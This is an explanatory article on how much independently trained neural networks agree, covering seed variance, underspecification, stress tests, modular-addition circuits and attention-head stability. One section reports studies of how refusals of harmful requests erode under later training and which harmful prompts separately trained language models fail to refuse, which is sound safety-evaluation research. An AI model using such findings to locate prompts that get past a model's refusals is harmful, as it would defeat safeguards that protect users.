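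This pattern depends on training for long enough. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected if mistakes were independent. After only 4 passes, it was 0.56 points rather than the expected 0.22, so briefly trained runs did differ in overall quality.

When a task has one right answer, two classifiers can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on a larger share of inputs than the sum of their error rates. The image classifiers averaged 94.42% accuracy, so two average runs can disagree on at most about 11% of pictures. Earlier work that the paper cites found that two runs typically disagree about as often as a single run is wrong, which would be between 5% and 6% here. Mutlu's matched digit networks fit the same pattern, since they were at least 97% accurate and disagreed on about 3.1%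 of pictures.

This limit is less helpful for language models. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, so even a very good model's first choice is often not the word that came next. Comparing models' full predictions is more informative than counting matching answers.

### Predictions that diverge while the loss falls

Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full next-token predictions of the PolyPythias models, using five seeds at each of the five sizes. They measured the KL divergence between the seeds' predictions for 4,662 tokens of text held out from training. They repeated this at checkpoints from step 0 to step 128,000 and found that agreement between seeds went through four phases.

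| Phase | Approximate steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | The models begin to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Increasingly accurate use of context |

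The loss kept falling even in the third phase, and a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the contexts in a text are the word "good", always followed by "morning", and the other half are the word "thank", always followed by "you". Two models begin by giving "morning" and "you" a probability of one half each in every context, so they make identical predictions and each have a loss of 0.69 nats.

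The first model then learns the rule for "good" and gives "morning" a probability of 0.99 after it, but it still guesses after "thank". The second model learns the rule for "thank" first. Each model's loss falls to about 0.35 nats. Their predictions, which used to be identical, now differ by a total variation distance of 0.49 in both contexts. If each model later learns the other rule, the loss falls to 0.01 nats and the predictions match again. Someone watching only the loss during the middle stage would see both runs improve equally, with no sign that the models had learned different rules.

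Among real models, larger ones reconverged faster in the last stage, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. This fits the limit derived above, because larger models reach lower loss and so can disagree less. Fehlauer and colleagues note that models that fit the source of the data perfectly would all be the same. The largest models in the experiment had 410 million parameters, so it doesn't show how closely much larger models agree.

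The average for the largest models probably makes them look less alike than they usually are, because it includes an unstable run. The five seeds were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 at 410 million parameters is one of the two outliers with loss spikes. Four of the ten pairs at that size include it.

The average also hides large differences between tokens. In a list of individual tokens from Fehlauer and colleagues, the divergence between seeds ranges from about 0.01 for the most consistent token to 2.87 for the least consistent, the capitalized fragment "LEY". Tokens in the middle of the ranking have a divergence of about 0.41. The list doesn't specify a model size or training step, so it is more useful as an illustration of the range than as a measurement of a finished model.

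After the models began to use context, their predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives diverged more than those for function words, and training left the seeds less alike on infrequent tokens. This may be partly because rare words contribute little to the average loss, but the experiment didn't test this. "Rare" here means infrequent within a few thousand tokens of ordinary text, which is still very common compared with an input that occurs once in a million.

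Two further checks suggest that the pattern holds for more than one measure and more than one kind of model. The first compared how strongly the seeds preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs where only one was grammatical, and the phases were broadly similar. The second used MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Its public checkpoints skip the first 20,000 steps, so the early phases weren't visible, but its seeds also diverged and then slowly reconverged.

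The results also warrant caution because the text sample was small and entirely in English. The fastest changes occurred while the learning rate was still increasing, so the timing of the early phases may partly reflect the training schedule.

### Matched scores before further training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually follow its first stage of training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They often then use preference optimization, which trains it to favor the better of two responses. If two models behave alike after one stage, we might expect the next stage to affect them alike.

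Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this expectation in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six branches of a partly trained language model with about a billion parameters. They trained each branch on 500 million more tokens from a different source, adding about 1% to what the model had already seen. The sources included ordinary web text, mathematical text, and safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They then fine-tuned all the branches identically to refuse harmful requests.

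After fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text branches differed by about one point on refusals, instruction following and general capability. The web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%. Preference optimization for helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch, so the safety-text branch went from refusing slightly less often to refusing about seven points more often.

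The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Lu and colleagues rewarded both branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and only 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. Neither kind of further training was meant to affect refusals.

The branches differed in the last data they received before fine-tuning, not in their seed. The experiment shows that a deliberate difference in the recipe can change how a model responds to further training, even when it leaves the usual scores almost unchanged. It doesn't show that two seeds of one recipe would respond differently. Lu and colleagues did repeat fine-tuning and preference optimization with three seeds. The standard deviation in lost refusals was 0.8 points for the web-text branch and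 0.1 for the safety-text branch, far less than the 8.2-point gap between them.

The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Two more branches received the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell by 34.8 points in the branch that received the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the branch that received it first. This is path dependence in Hebbar and Hubinger's sense, since only the order of the data changed.

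The evidence that the branches behaved alike before the further training is weaker than the word "matched" suggests. Lu and colleagues matched average scores, as Mutlu did, so comparing the branches' answers one by one might have revealed a difference at that stage. Some of the scores were also unlikely to distinguish the models. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, the safety-text branch scored 24.8%, about the same as random guessing.

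The result for refusals is more solid. The first method counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which a model could use before complying anyway. A separate classifier that judges the meaning of the response found nearly the same gap between the branches. But it found at most a weak difference in how harmful their responses were, and the safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests that looked risky. The safety text helped preserve a general tendency to refuse, which does not by itself make the model safer.

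The effect shrank with more prior training. When Lu and colleagues started the branches from a model that had already seen 504 billion tokens, the safety text's advantage fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds. From a model that had seen about 4 trillion tokens, the advantage was about half a point, and the extra 500 million tokens were about 0.01% of the training data. They didn't test whether a larger final portion, such as 1% (40 billion tokens), would restore the effect.

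## Checking answers on unfamiliar inputs

Training corrects a model's answers only on the inputs it supplies. On any other input, the answer depends on which rule the model learned. In the example of red squares and blue circles, four models agreed on every training picture, but one gave different answers when the colors were swapped. If a new setting changes only how common each input is, agreement on familiar inputs still limits how much the models can disagree there. It sets no such limit for inputs that training could not have supplied.

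### How far agreement has to carry over

Suppose two models each give one answer per input. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if they differ on input *x* and 0 if they agree. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of meeting *x* in training and *Q*(*x*) the probability of meeting it in the new setting. The models' rate of disagreement is the sum of *P*(*x*)*d*(*x*) over all inputs in training, and the sum of *Q*(*x*)*d*(*x*) in the new setting. If no input is more than *w* times as common in the new setting as in training, then *Q*(*x*) ≤ *wP*(*x*) for every *x*, and therefore:

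Σ *Q*(*x*)*d*(*x*) ≤ *w* Σ *P*(*x*)*d*(*x*)

Disagreement on new inputs is at most *w* times the disagreement on training inputs. If two models disagree on 0.1% of training inputs and *w* is 50, they disagree on at most 5% of new inputs. The derivation only requires that *d* is never negative, so the bound also holds for graded measures such as total variation distance.

The limit can be reached exactly. Suppose 1% of the training questions are about medicine, and the two models disagree on 10% of those and on nothing else. Their overall disagreement is 0.1%. A hospital then uses the models on a mix in which half the questions are medical questions of the same sort. Medical questions are 50 times as common as in training, so overall disagreement also rises 50-fold, to 5%.

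The limit is useful only if the models agree very closely. Mutlu's matched digit networks disagreed on about 3.1% of familiar pictures, so the limit exceeds 100% once *w* is above 32. Developers also rarely know *w* for text or pictures, because they can't calculate how likely their data source was to produce a particular page or photograph. They can estimate *w* if the new setting only changes the mix of known categories, as in the hospital example.

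An input that could never appear in training has *P*(*x*) = 0, so no value of *w* satisfies the condition. If 10% of the new inputs are of this kind, the models might disagree on all of them, so the limit in the earlier example rises from 5% to 15%. If all the new inputs are of this kind, the limit is 100%, even for two models that never disagreed in training, such as the red-square models A and B.

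### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much this matters in practice. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and in the order of the training examples.

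The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. In the training data, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually follows from it, so a model could score well by checking for shared words without working out who did what to whom. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on some of the new pairs. The table shows how the copies did on four types of pair, with examples that follow the same patterns as the original test pairs.

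| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cook thanked the driver. | The driver thanked the cook. | No | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The cook near the driver thanked the nurse. | The nurse thanked the driver. | No | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The cook was thanked by the driver. | The cook thanked the driver. | No | 0% | 1% | 4% |
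| The cook was thanked by the driver. | The driver thanked the cook. | Yes | 99% | 100% | 100% |

McCoy and colleagues counted only whether a model said that the second sentence in each pair follows, so there were two possible answers. A copy that scored 0% and a copy that scored 66% must therefore have disagreed on at least 66% of the pairs in the first row, even though their scores on the familiar task were within about a point of each other.

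The copies did converge on some unfamiliar sentences. On passive sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, no copy scored above 4%, so all of them made the same mistake on almost every sentence.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) sorts the 100 copies into two groups by their scores on word-overlap sentences where the shortcut fails. One group used grammar with some success, and the other treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Earlier work had found almost the same two groups with a weight-blending test like that of Kwok and colleagues. The average score in each row therefore depends partly on how many copies fell into each group.

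McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can reach many low points of the loss equally easily, so small chance differences decide where a run ends up. They suggested using models with stronger built-in preferences among rules, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence. In the limit derived above, broader data would lower *w* by making the new inputs less rare in training.

### Underspecification and stress tests

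D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. The usual test can't distinguish these models, so an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets. These models may behave very differently in use.

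D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well and different runs learn different ones, from failures that every run would share. Other researchers had found that a skin lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Those marks help predict the label in the training data, so one would expect every identically trained model to rely on them. Comparing runs can therefore reveal an underspecified recipe, but not a defect that all the runs share. Similarly, an agent that learns from rewards may pursue the wrong object in a new setting, whether or not other runs of the same recipe do.

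D'Amour and colleagues give one example that doesn't involve a neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, infected people pass on the disease at a rate *β* per day and stay infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.3 per day if *β* is 0.5 and *D* is 5, and also if *β* is 0.4 and *D* is 10, so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second. When they fitted such a model to early data, the starting guess for *D* determined which forecast they got.

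One recommended check is the stress test, a set of inputs that tests a particular expectation about how a model should behave. A stress test exposes a difference between training runs if the learned rules give different answers to its inputs. For example, a blue square separates a model that classifies by color from one that classifies by shape, and "The driver thanked the cook" separates a model that uses word order from one that counts shared words. Some stress tests use inputs from a different source, such as photographs with simulated snow. Others compare a model's scores for different groups of people, or change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

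To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model several times with a minor change, usually to the random seed. They confirmed that the runs scored nearly the same on familiar inputs, then compared them on stress tests. They also checked whether scores on familiar inputs predicted scores on the stress tests, and whether the runs differed by more than chance would explain.

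Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

Another test used photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Two runs disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the same categories and on 50.9% of the unusual ones. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the classifiers were right on only 25.9% of the unusual photographs, and with 113 categories, two wrong answers could easily differ. Accuracy on the unusual photographs had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across runs, so the runs scored similarly while disagreeing on about half of the photographs. Runs of a larger model with much more pretraining disagreed less, on 9.4% of the ordinary photographs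 and 25.3% of the unusual ones, but the rate still more than doubled.

The same pattern appeared in medical images. Ten classifiers learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs taken with four types of camera. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of these types, but one's were much more reliable than the other's for a fifth type that was not in the training data.

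D'Amour and colleagues extended McCoy's experiment by varying the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five copies of a larger BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times. Scores on the familiar sentence task again fell within about a point of each other. Scores on the sentence pairs that expose the shortcut varied with both seeds, and their rank correlation with the familiar scores was only 0.07. Choosing the run with the best familiar score would therefore have done almost nothing to help find one that avoided the shortcut.

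They also used 100 fine-tuned copies to measure reliance on gender stereotypes when deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The copies' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model.

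### Refusals across training runs

Most of these experiments used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured whether chat-style language models refuse the same harmful requests after separate training runs. They used 25 data recipes. Unlike a full training recipe, a data recipe covers only the pretraining text and how it was filtered and mixed. For each one, they used three billion-parameter models pretrained from different seeds. They then gave every model the same instruction and safety training, once with each of two further seeds, producing 150 models.

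Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, and an automated judge recorded whether it refused. Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between two models' refusal rates across the prompts, correcting for the noise from using only 20 responses. The last column of the table shows, among prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, the share that the other model also failed to refuse at least 90% of the time.

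| What the two models share | Correlation of refusal rates | Same prompt reliably not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the seed for the later training made almost no difference to which prompts a model refused. Changing the pretraining seed made a substantial difference, and changing the pretraining data as well added little more. The new pretraining run lowered the correlation between models' refusals 5.4 times as much as the new data recipe lowered it further. The three kinds of model pair ranked in this order for every data recipe.

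Even a correlation of 0.811 may overstate how similar the runs are. Almost every model refuses certain prompts and few models refuse certain others, so any two models will agree to some extent. When Chang and colleagues removed these general effects for a subset of 1,212 prompts, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only a data recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

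The results were different for the overall refusal rate, which doesn't affect the correlation. Two models would correlate perfectly if one refused every prompt exactly ten points less often than the other. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in overall rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training. The data recipe mattered most for how often a model refused, although it mattered little for which prompts it refused. This ranking is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, at 12% to 70% for the data recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run.

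Repeating the seed didn't reproduce the pattern of refusals. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. After the later training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, had no detectable effect. The rounding differences between GPU runs described at the start probably explain why repeating the seed didn't reproduce the pattern.

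The prompts were only somewhat unfamiliar, because the safety training included similar requests, although Chang and colleagues dropped test prompts that overlapped with it. The automated judge also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. When two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more closely, by 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294).

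The largest models had a billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026. For the data recipe tested at all three sizes, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes in that range are too few to predict what happens in much larger models. Testing larger models directly would take a lot of compute, since other researchers needed about 15,000 GPU-hours for each of ten runs with 7 billion parameters.

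### Robustness of image classifiers

Seeds can also make a large difference to how well a classifier withstands small changes to a picture. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds. They tested each network on 100 pictures, using software that tries to prove that the network's answer will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

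Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one limit on the size of the change, the software proved the answers safe for 54.3% of pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. Each network's results on one half of the 100 pictures closely matched its results on the other half, with a correlation of at least 96.6%, so the choice of pictures doesn't explain these differences.

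The contrast with accuracy comes partly from the study's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network when its accuracy passed 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. The software had only five minutes per picture, and when it found no proof, the answer might still have been safe. So some of the spread could come from differences in how easy the networks were to analyze. But a developer who needed a proof of safety would have gotten very different results from different seeds.

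The size of the permitted change also affected the spread. With a slightly smaller change, the average rose to 81.6% and the standard deviation fell to 22.3 points. With a slightly larger one, the average was 22.3% and the standard deviation was 20.5 points. A test can't reveal much difference between runs if nearly all of them pass or nearly all of them fail.

### Choosing the inputs, the runs and the summary

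The right inputs depend on which rules the model might have learned. A developer who suspects a shortcut can collect inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This kind of stress test can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and success on one stress test doesn't reliably predict success on others. Scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated across the 100 sentence models that D'Amour and colleagues tested. Once a developer trains on the stress inputs, they are no longer unfamiliar, and good results on them may only show that the model has learned those particular inputs.

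As with familiar inputs, small test sets can exaggerate the differences between runs. In D'Amour and colleagues' study of skin-condition classifiers, accuracy varied more between runs on some skin types than it did overall. The extra variation was consistent with chance for one of these types, which had 437 pictures, but probably not for another, which had 798.

Comparing models' internal activity on familiar inputs does not reliably replace testing them on stress inputs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tried this with three measures of similarity. On McCoy's 100 copies, the internal differences had a rank correlation of about 0.46 to 0.57 with differences in score on the word-overlap sentences. The method mostly failed on two other sets of models, with correlations of 0.24 or lower for 100 sentence models that varied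 in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and 0.06 or lower for 100 small image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures.

The runs have to vary at the stage of training that matters most. If Chang and colleagues had repeated only the later training, they would have found a correlation of 0.984 and might have concluded that refusals converge. But pretraining isn't always the stage that matters most. McCoy's copies shared their pretraining and still varied widely, and Chang and colleagues cite work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on task predictions than a new pretraining seed. Unless a developer knows which stage matters, repeating all of training is safer, though it costs far more.

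If one training run in five fails, a sample of three will contain no failures about half the time. Reporting the median can also hide failures, because the median of five runs can stay high even if two of them fail completely. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models to judge whether two objects were the same and then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of object. For their best type of model, the median accuracy over five seeds was above 95% on all three unfamiliar sets. They note in a footnote that one of those five seeds did much worse, as did two of five for another type of model.

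An average across runs is useful for comparing recipes, but it can hide clusters of the kind that Hebbar and Hubinger describe. The worst run is more relevant if the developer might release any of them, but the worst of 100 runs will usually look worse than the worst of ten from the same recipe.

The best run can make a method look better than it is. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests a method for making image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. The baseline scored 32.9% on those pictures. Eight runs of the method with different seeds scored between 34.2% and 37.6%, so the improvement ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 points. On clean pictures, the eight runs were within 0.3 points of each other.

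Choosing the run that does best on a stress test is reasonable if the developer then checks it on new stress inputs. Le and Cao found that a good seed's advantage may not carry over to other inputs. When they trained networks to detect frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation between the networks' results on two halves of the test pictures was as low as 31%.

A developer who releases a single model can stress-test that model directly, so the results of other runs matter less. But Chang and colleagues suggest that a model from a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own search for harmful requests that it fails to refuse.

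## Comparing internal mechanisms

The red-square models A and D gave identical answers, but A detected red with one unit and D with two. Whether two runs converge in mechanism therefore depends on how detailed the comparison is.

Researchers compare networks at roughly five degrees of detail:

- **Weights.** Every connection has the same strength in both networks.
- **Units.** Each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs.
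- **Circuits.** The same arrangement of units and connections does the same job in both.
- **Representations.** A layer's activity, taken as a whole, arranges inputs in the same way, for example by placing "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "bridge".
- **Algorithm.** Both networks carry out the same procedure, whichever units they use for it.

Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights match on all five. A match in algorithm doesn't guarantee a match on the other four, as A and D show.

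### Why weights are hard to compare

Reordering the units in a layer changes the list of weights but not the outputs. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders, so two runs that learned exactly the same units would almost certainly have weights that look unrelated.

The sizes of weights are also partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights and bias that lead into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it does not change the network's outputs.

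Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also hold the same information in rotated form. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its own results to it. Suppose a model uses two of these numbers to record whether a word is plural and whether it has a capital letter, so that "dogs" is (1, 0) and "Dogs" is (1, 1). Another model might rotate these points by 45 degrees, with "dogs" at (0.71, 0.71) and "Dogs" at (0, 1.41). A later unit in the first model detects plurals by multiplying the two numbers by 1 and 0 and adding the results. The matching unit in the second model multiplies them by 0.71 and 0.71 instead, and both units get 1 for both words. As long as the normalization steps between layers treat all directions alike, no test of the outputs can distinguish the two models.

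Researchers deal with these freedoms in two ways. They can align the networks before comparing them, either by pairing each unit with its most similar counterpart or by finding the rotation that brings the first network's activity closest to the second's (a Procrustes fit). Or they can use a measure that reordering and rotation don't affect. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, measures how similar each network's activity is for every pair of inputs, then compares these similarities between the two networks.

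Choosing a comparison method means choosing which differences to ignore. CKA, for example, does not distinguish between a concept carried by one unit and the same concept spread over 500. That is reasonable for finding out what information a layer holds, but not for finding out which unit to remove.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Networks small enough for researchers to analyze in detail can learn it, so it has become the main test case for whether training reliably finds one algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Some had ordinary attention, in which training can adjust how much each position draws on the others, and the rest had constant attention.

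Both kinds of network usually arranged the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The network with ordinary attention then followed a procedure that researchers had already found in similar networks, and which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock:

1. Place the two inputs on the circle, at 300 and 90 degrees.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees.
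3. Choose the number that sits at 30 degrees, which is 1.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it has to add angles by multiplying these coordinates, which ordinary attention can do. The cosine of the sum is cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90°, or about 0.87, which is the cosine of 30°.

The network with constant attention used a different procedure, the Pizza:

1. Place the two inputs on the same circle. In coordinates, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1).
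2. Average the two points. The result is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle, 15 degrees around from the starting direction.
3. Find which line through the center passes through that point. Each answer has its own line, at half the answer's angle. The answer 1 sits at 30 degrees, so its line is at 15 degrees.

Other pairs that add up to 1 fall on the same line. The average of 6 and 7, for example, lies at 195 degrees, directly across the center. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the procedure its name. It needs only averages and absolute values, and ReLU units can compute absolute values easily.

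Unlike the Clock, the Pizza fails on numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Pairs such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 all average to the center, so the network gives both pairs the same output, even though the right answers are 8 and 10. In general, the Clock gives the right answer the same score whatever the inputs, while the Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(half the angle between the inputs)|.

| Inputs | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
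|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart in trained networks. They measured how much the score for the right answer varied among pairs of inputs the same distance apart, as a fraction of its overall variation. The fraction was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention, as expected if the first used the Pizza and the second the Clock.

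Trained networks compensate for the weakness by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the Clock network's was 100%.

Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes to the settings or starting weights could switch a network from one algorithm to another, even with the same training data. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used procedures that didn't involve a circle. At this level of detail, training on a very simple task was path-dependent.

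### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They base this procedure on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. To find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, for example, one can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 each time. Of the numbers from 0 to 11, only 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and only 1, 5 and 9 do when divided by 4. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

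A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so networks can't use the Chinese remainder theorem exactly. McCracken and colleagues propose that they approximate it. Each unit responds to a group of numbers close together on one of the circles. Each circle groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them.

The right answer can beat every wrong one with few circles. McCracken and colleagues proved a formula for how many randomly chosen circles are enough for it to win by a given margin. To win by a tenth of the maximum score at least half the time, four circles are enough for 59 numbers, and 12 are enough for a million. In networks they trained on moduli of widely varying size, the number of circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus, matching the formula.

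McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, a template that leaves the details open. For example, the same search procedure can compile to very different machine code depending on how a programmer stores the list of places to visit. On this account, the networks converge on the template but not on the circuit that carries it out. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) treats all the units that belong to one representation as a single object and compares the objects' shapes across hundreds of circuits. It concludes that constant and ordinary attention lead to equivalent representations as well as the same algorithm.

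The disagreement is partly about which differences matter. The template applies to both kinds of network, but unlike the Pizza formula, it doesn't predict which sums will be hard for a particular network. When the constant-attention network was cut down to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The template may be enough for someone who wants to know whether networks learn similar solutions to similar problems, but predicting a network's errors would require the finer description.

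Researchers can also disagree about how a single kind of network works. McCracken and colleagues describe an earlier disagreement over networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list). One group explained the networks' method by extending the idea of adding angles. Another group analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sets of related permutations. So a report that two runs share an algorithm depends on the investigators' explanation being right for both.

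### One algorithm on 154 units or 254

Even networks with the same algorithm can spread it over different numbers of units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add with 31 numbers and varied the learning rule, which calculates a correction for each unit and turns it into changes to the weights. Every rule that produced a network able to handle new sums led to the same algorithm, based on circles and added angles. They checked for the Pizza algorithm and didn't find it.

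The measure of size was an effective count of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. It adds up the strengths of the units' outgoing weights, squares the total, and divides by the sum of the squared strengths. Four units with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as 4, while strengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6.

With the usual rule, the algorithm occupied about 154 effective units, and about 84 of the 256 units did almost nothing. Sager and colleagues then changed the rule so that every unit received a correction of the same size, and the number of effective units rose to about 254. Training loss barely changed, but accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In layers of 2,048 units, the algorithm occupied 332 effective units with the usual rule and 2,046 with the changed rule. The random seed made little difference to these counts.

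The share of the layer in use depends somewhat on the measure. When Sager and colleagues removed units one at a time and recorded how much the score for the right answer changed, they found that the equalized network used 80% of the layer and the other network used 42%. Measured by outgoing weights, the shares were 99% and 60%.

This difference would matter to anyone planning to modify the networks. When Sager and colleagues deleted units at random, the networks that used more units kept more of their accuracy. Networks with smaller circuits could lose more units to deliberate pruning, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by using idle units. So two runs can share data, starting weights and an algorithm but respond differently to damage and further training. The subtraction result may be a small-scale parallel to the language models described earlier, which had similar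 scores but lost different amounts of their refusal behavior in later training.

Circuits can also change after a network has learned its task. Sager and colleagues took networks that had learned addition under the usual training rule and continued training them with equalized corrections. The computation spread over more units, with no loss of accuracy. A map of the important units made midway through training can therefore become outdated even if the algorithm doesn't change.

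*Same features, different encodings* reports a similar result for its three tasks. Both routes through training led to the same features, but one could produce an encoding up to ten times as efficient as the other's.

### Attention heads across seeds

Researchers can't yet write down the full algorithm of a language model, so they compare parts of models instead. Most often they compare attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens in a text to determine where to draw information from. Heads are easy to compare because their weights refer to positions in the text, which are the same for every model, so researchers don't need to apply a rotation to align the models first.

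Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small language models. They made 50 runs of each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five of each with 12 layers, the largest of which had 124 million parameters. They scored each head in four steps:

1. Give two runs the same prompts and record every head's attention weights.
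2. Take a head from the first run and calculate its similarity to each head in the same layer of the second. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap.
3. Keep the score of the best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results.

In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least consistent in the deeper models, and their heads were the least like one another within a single model. Allowing a head to match a head in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

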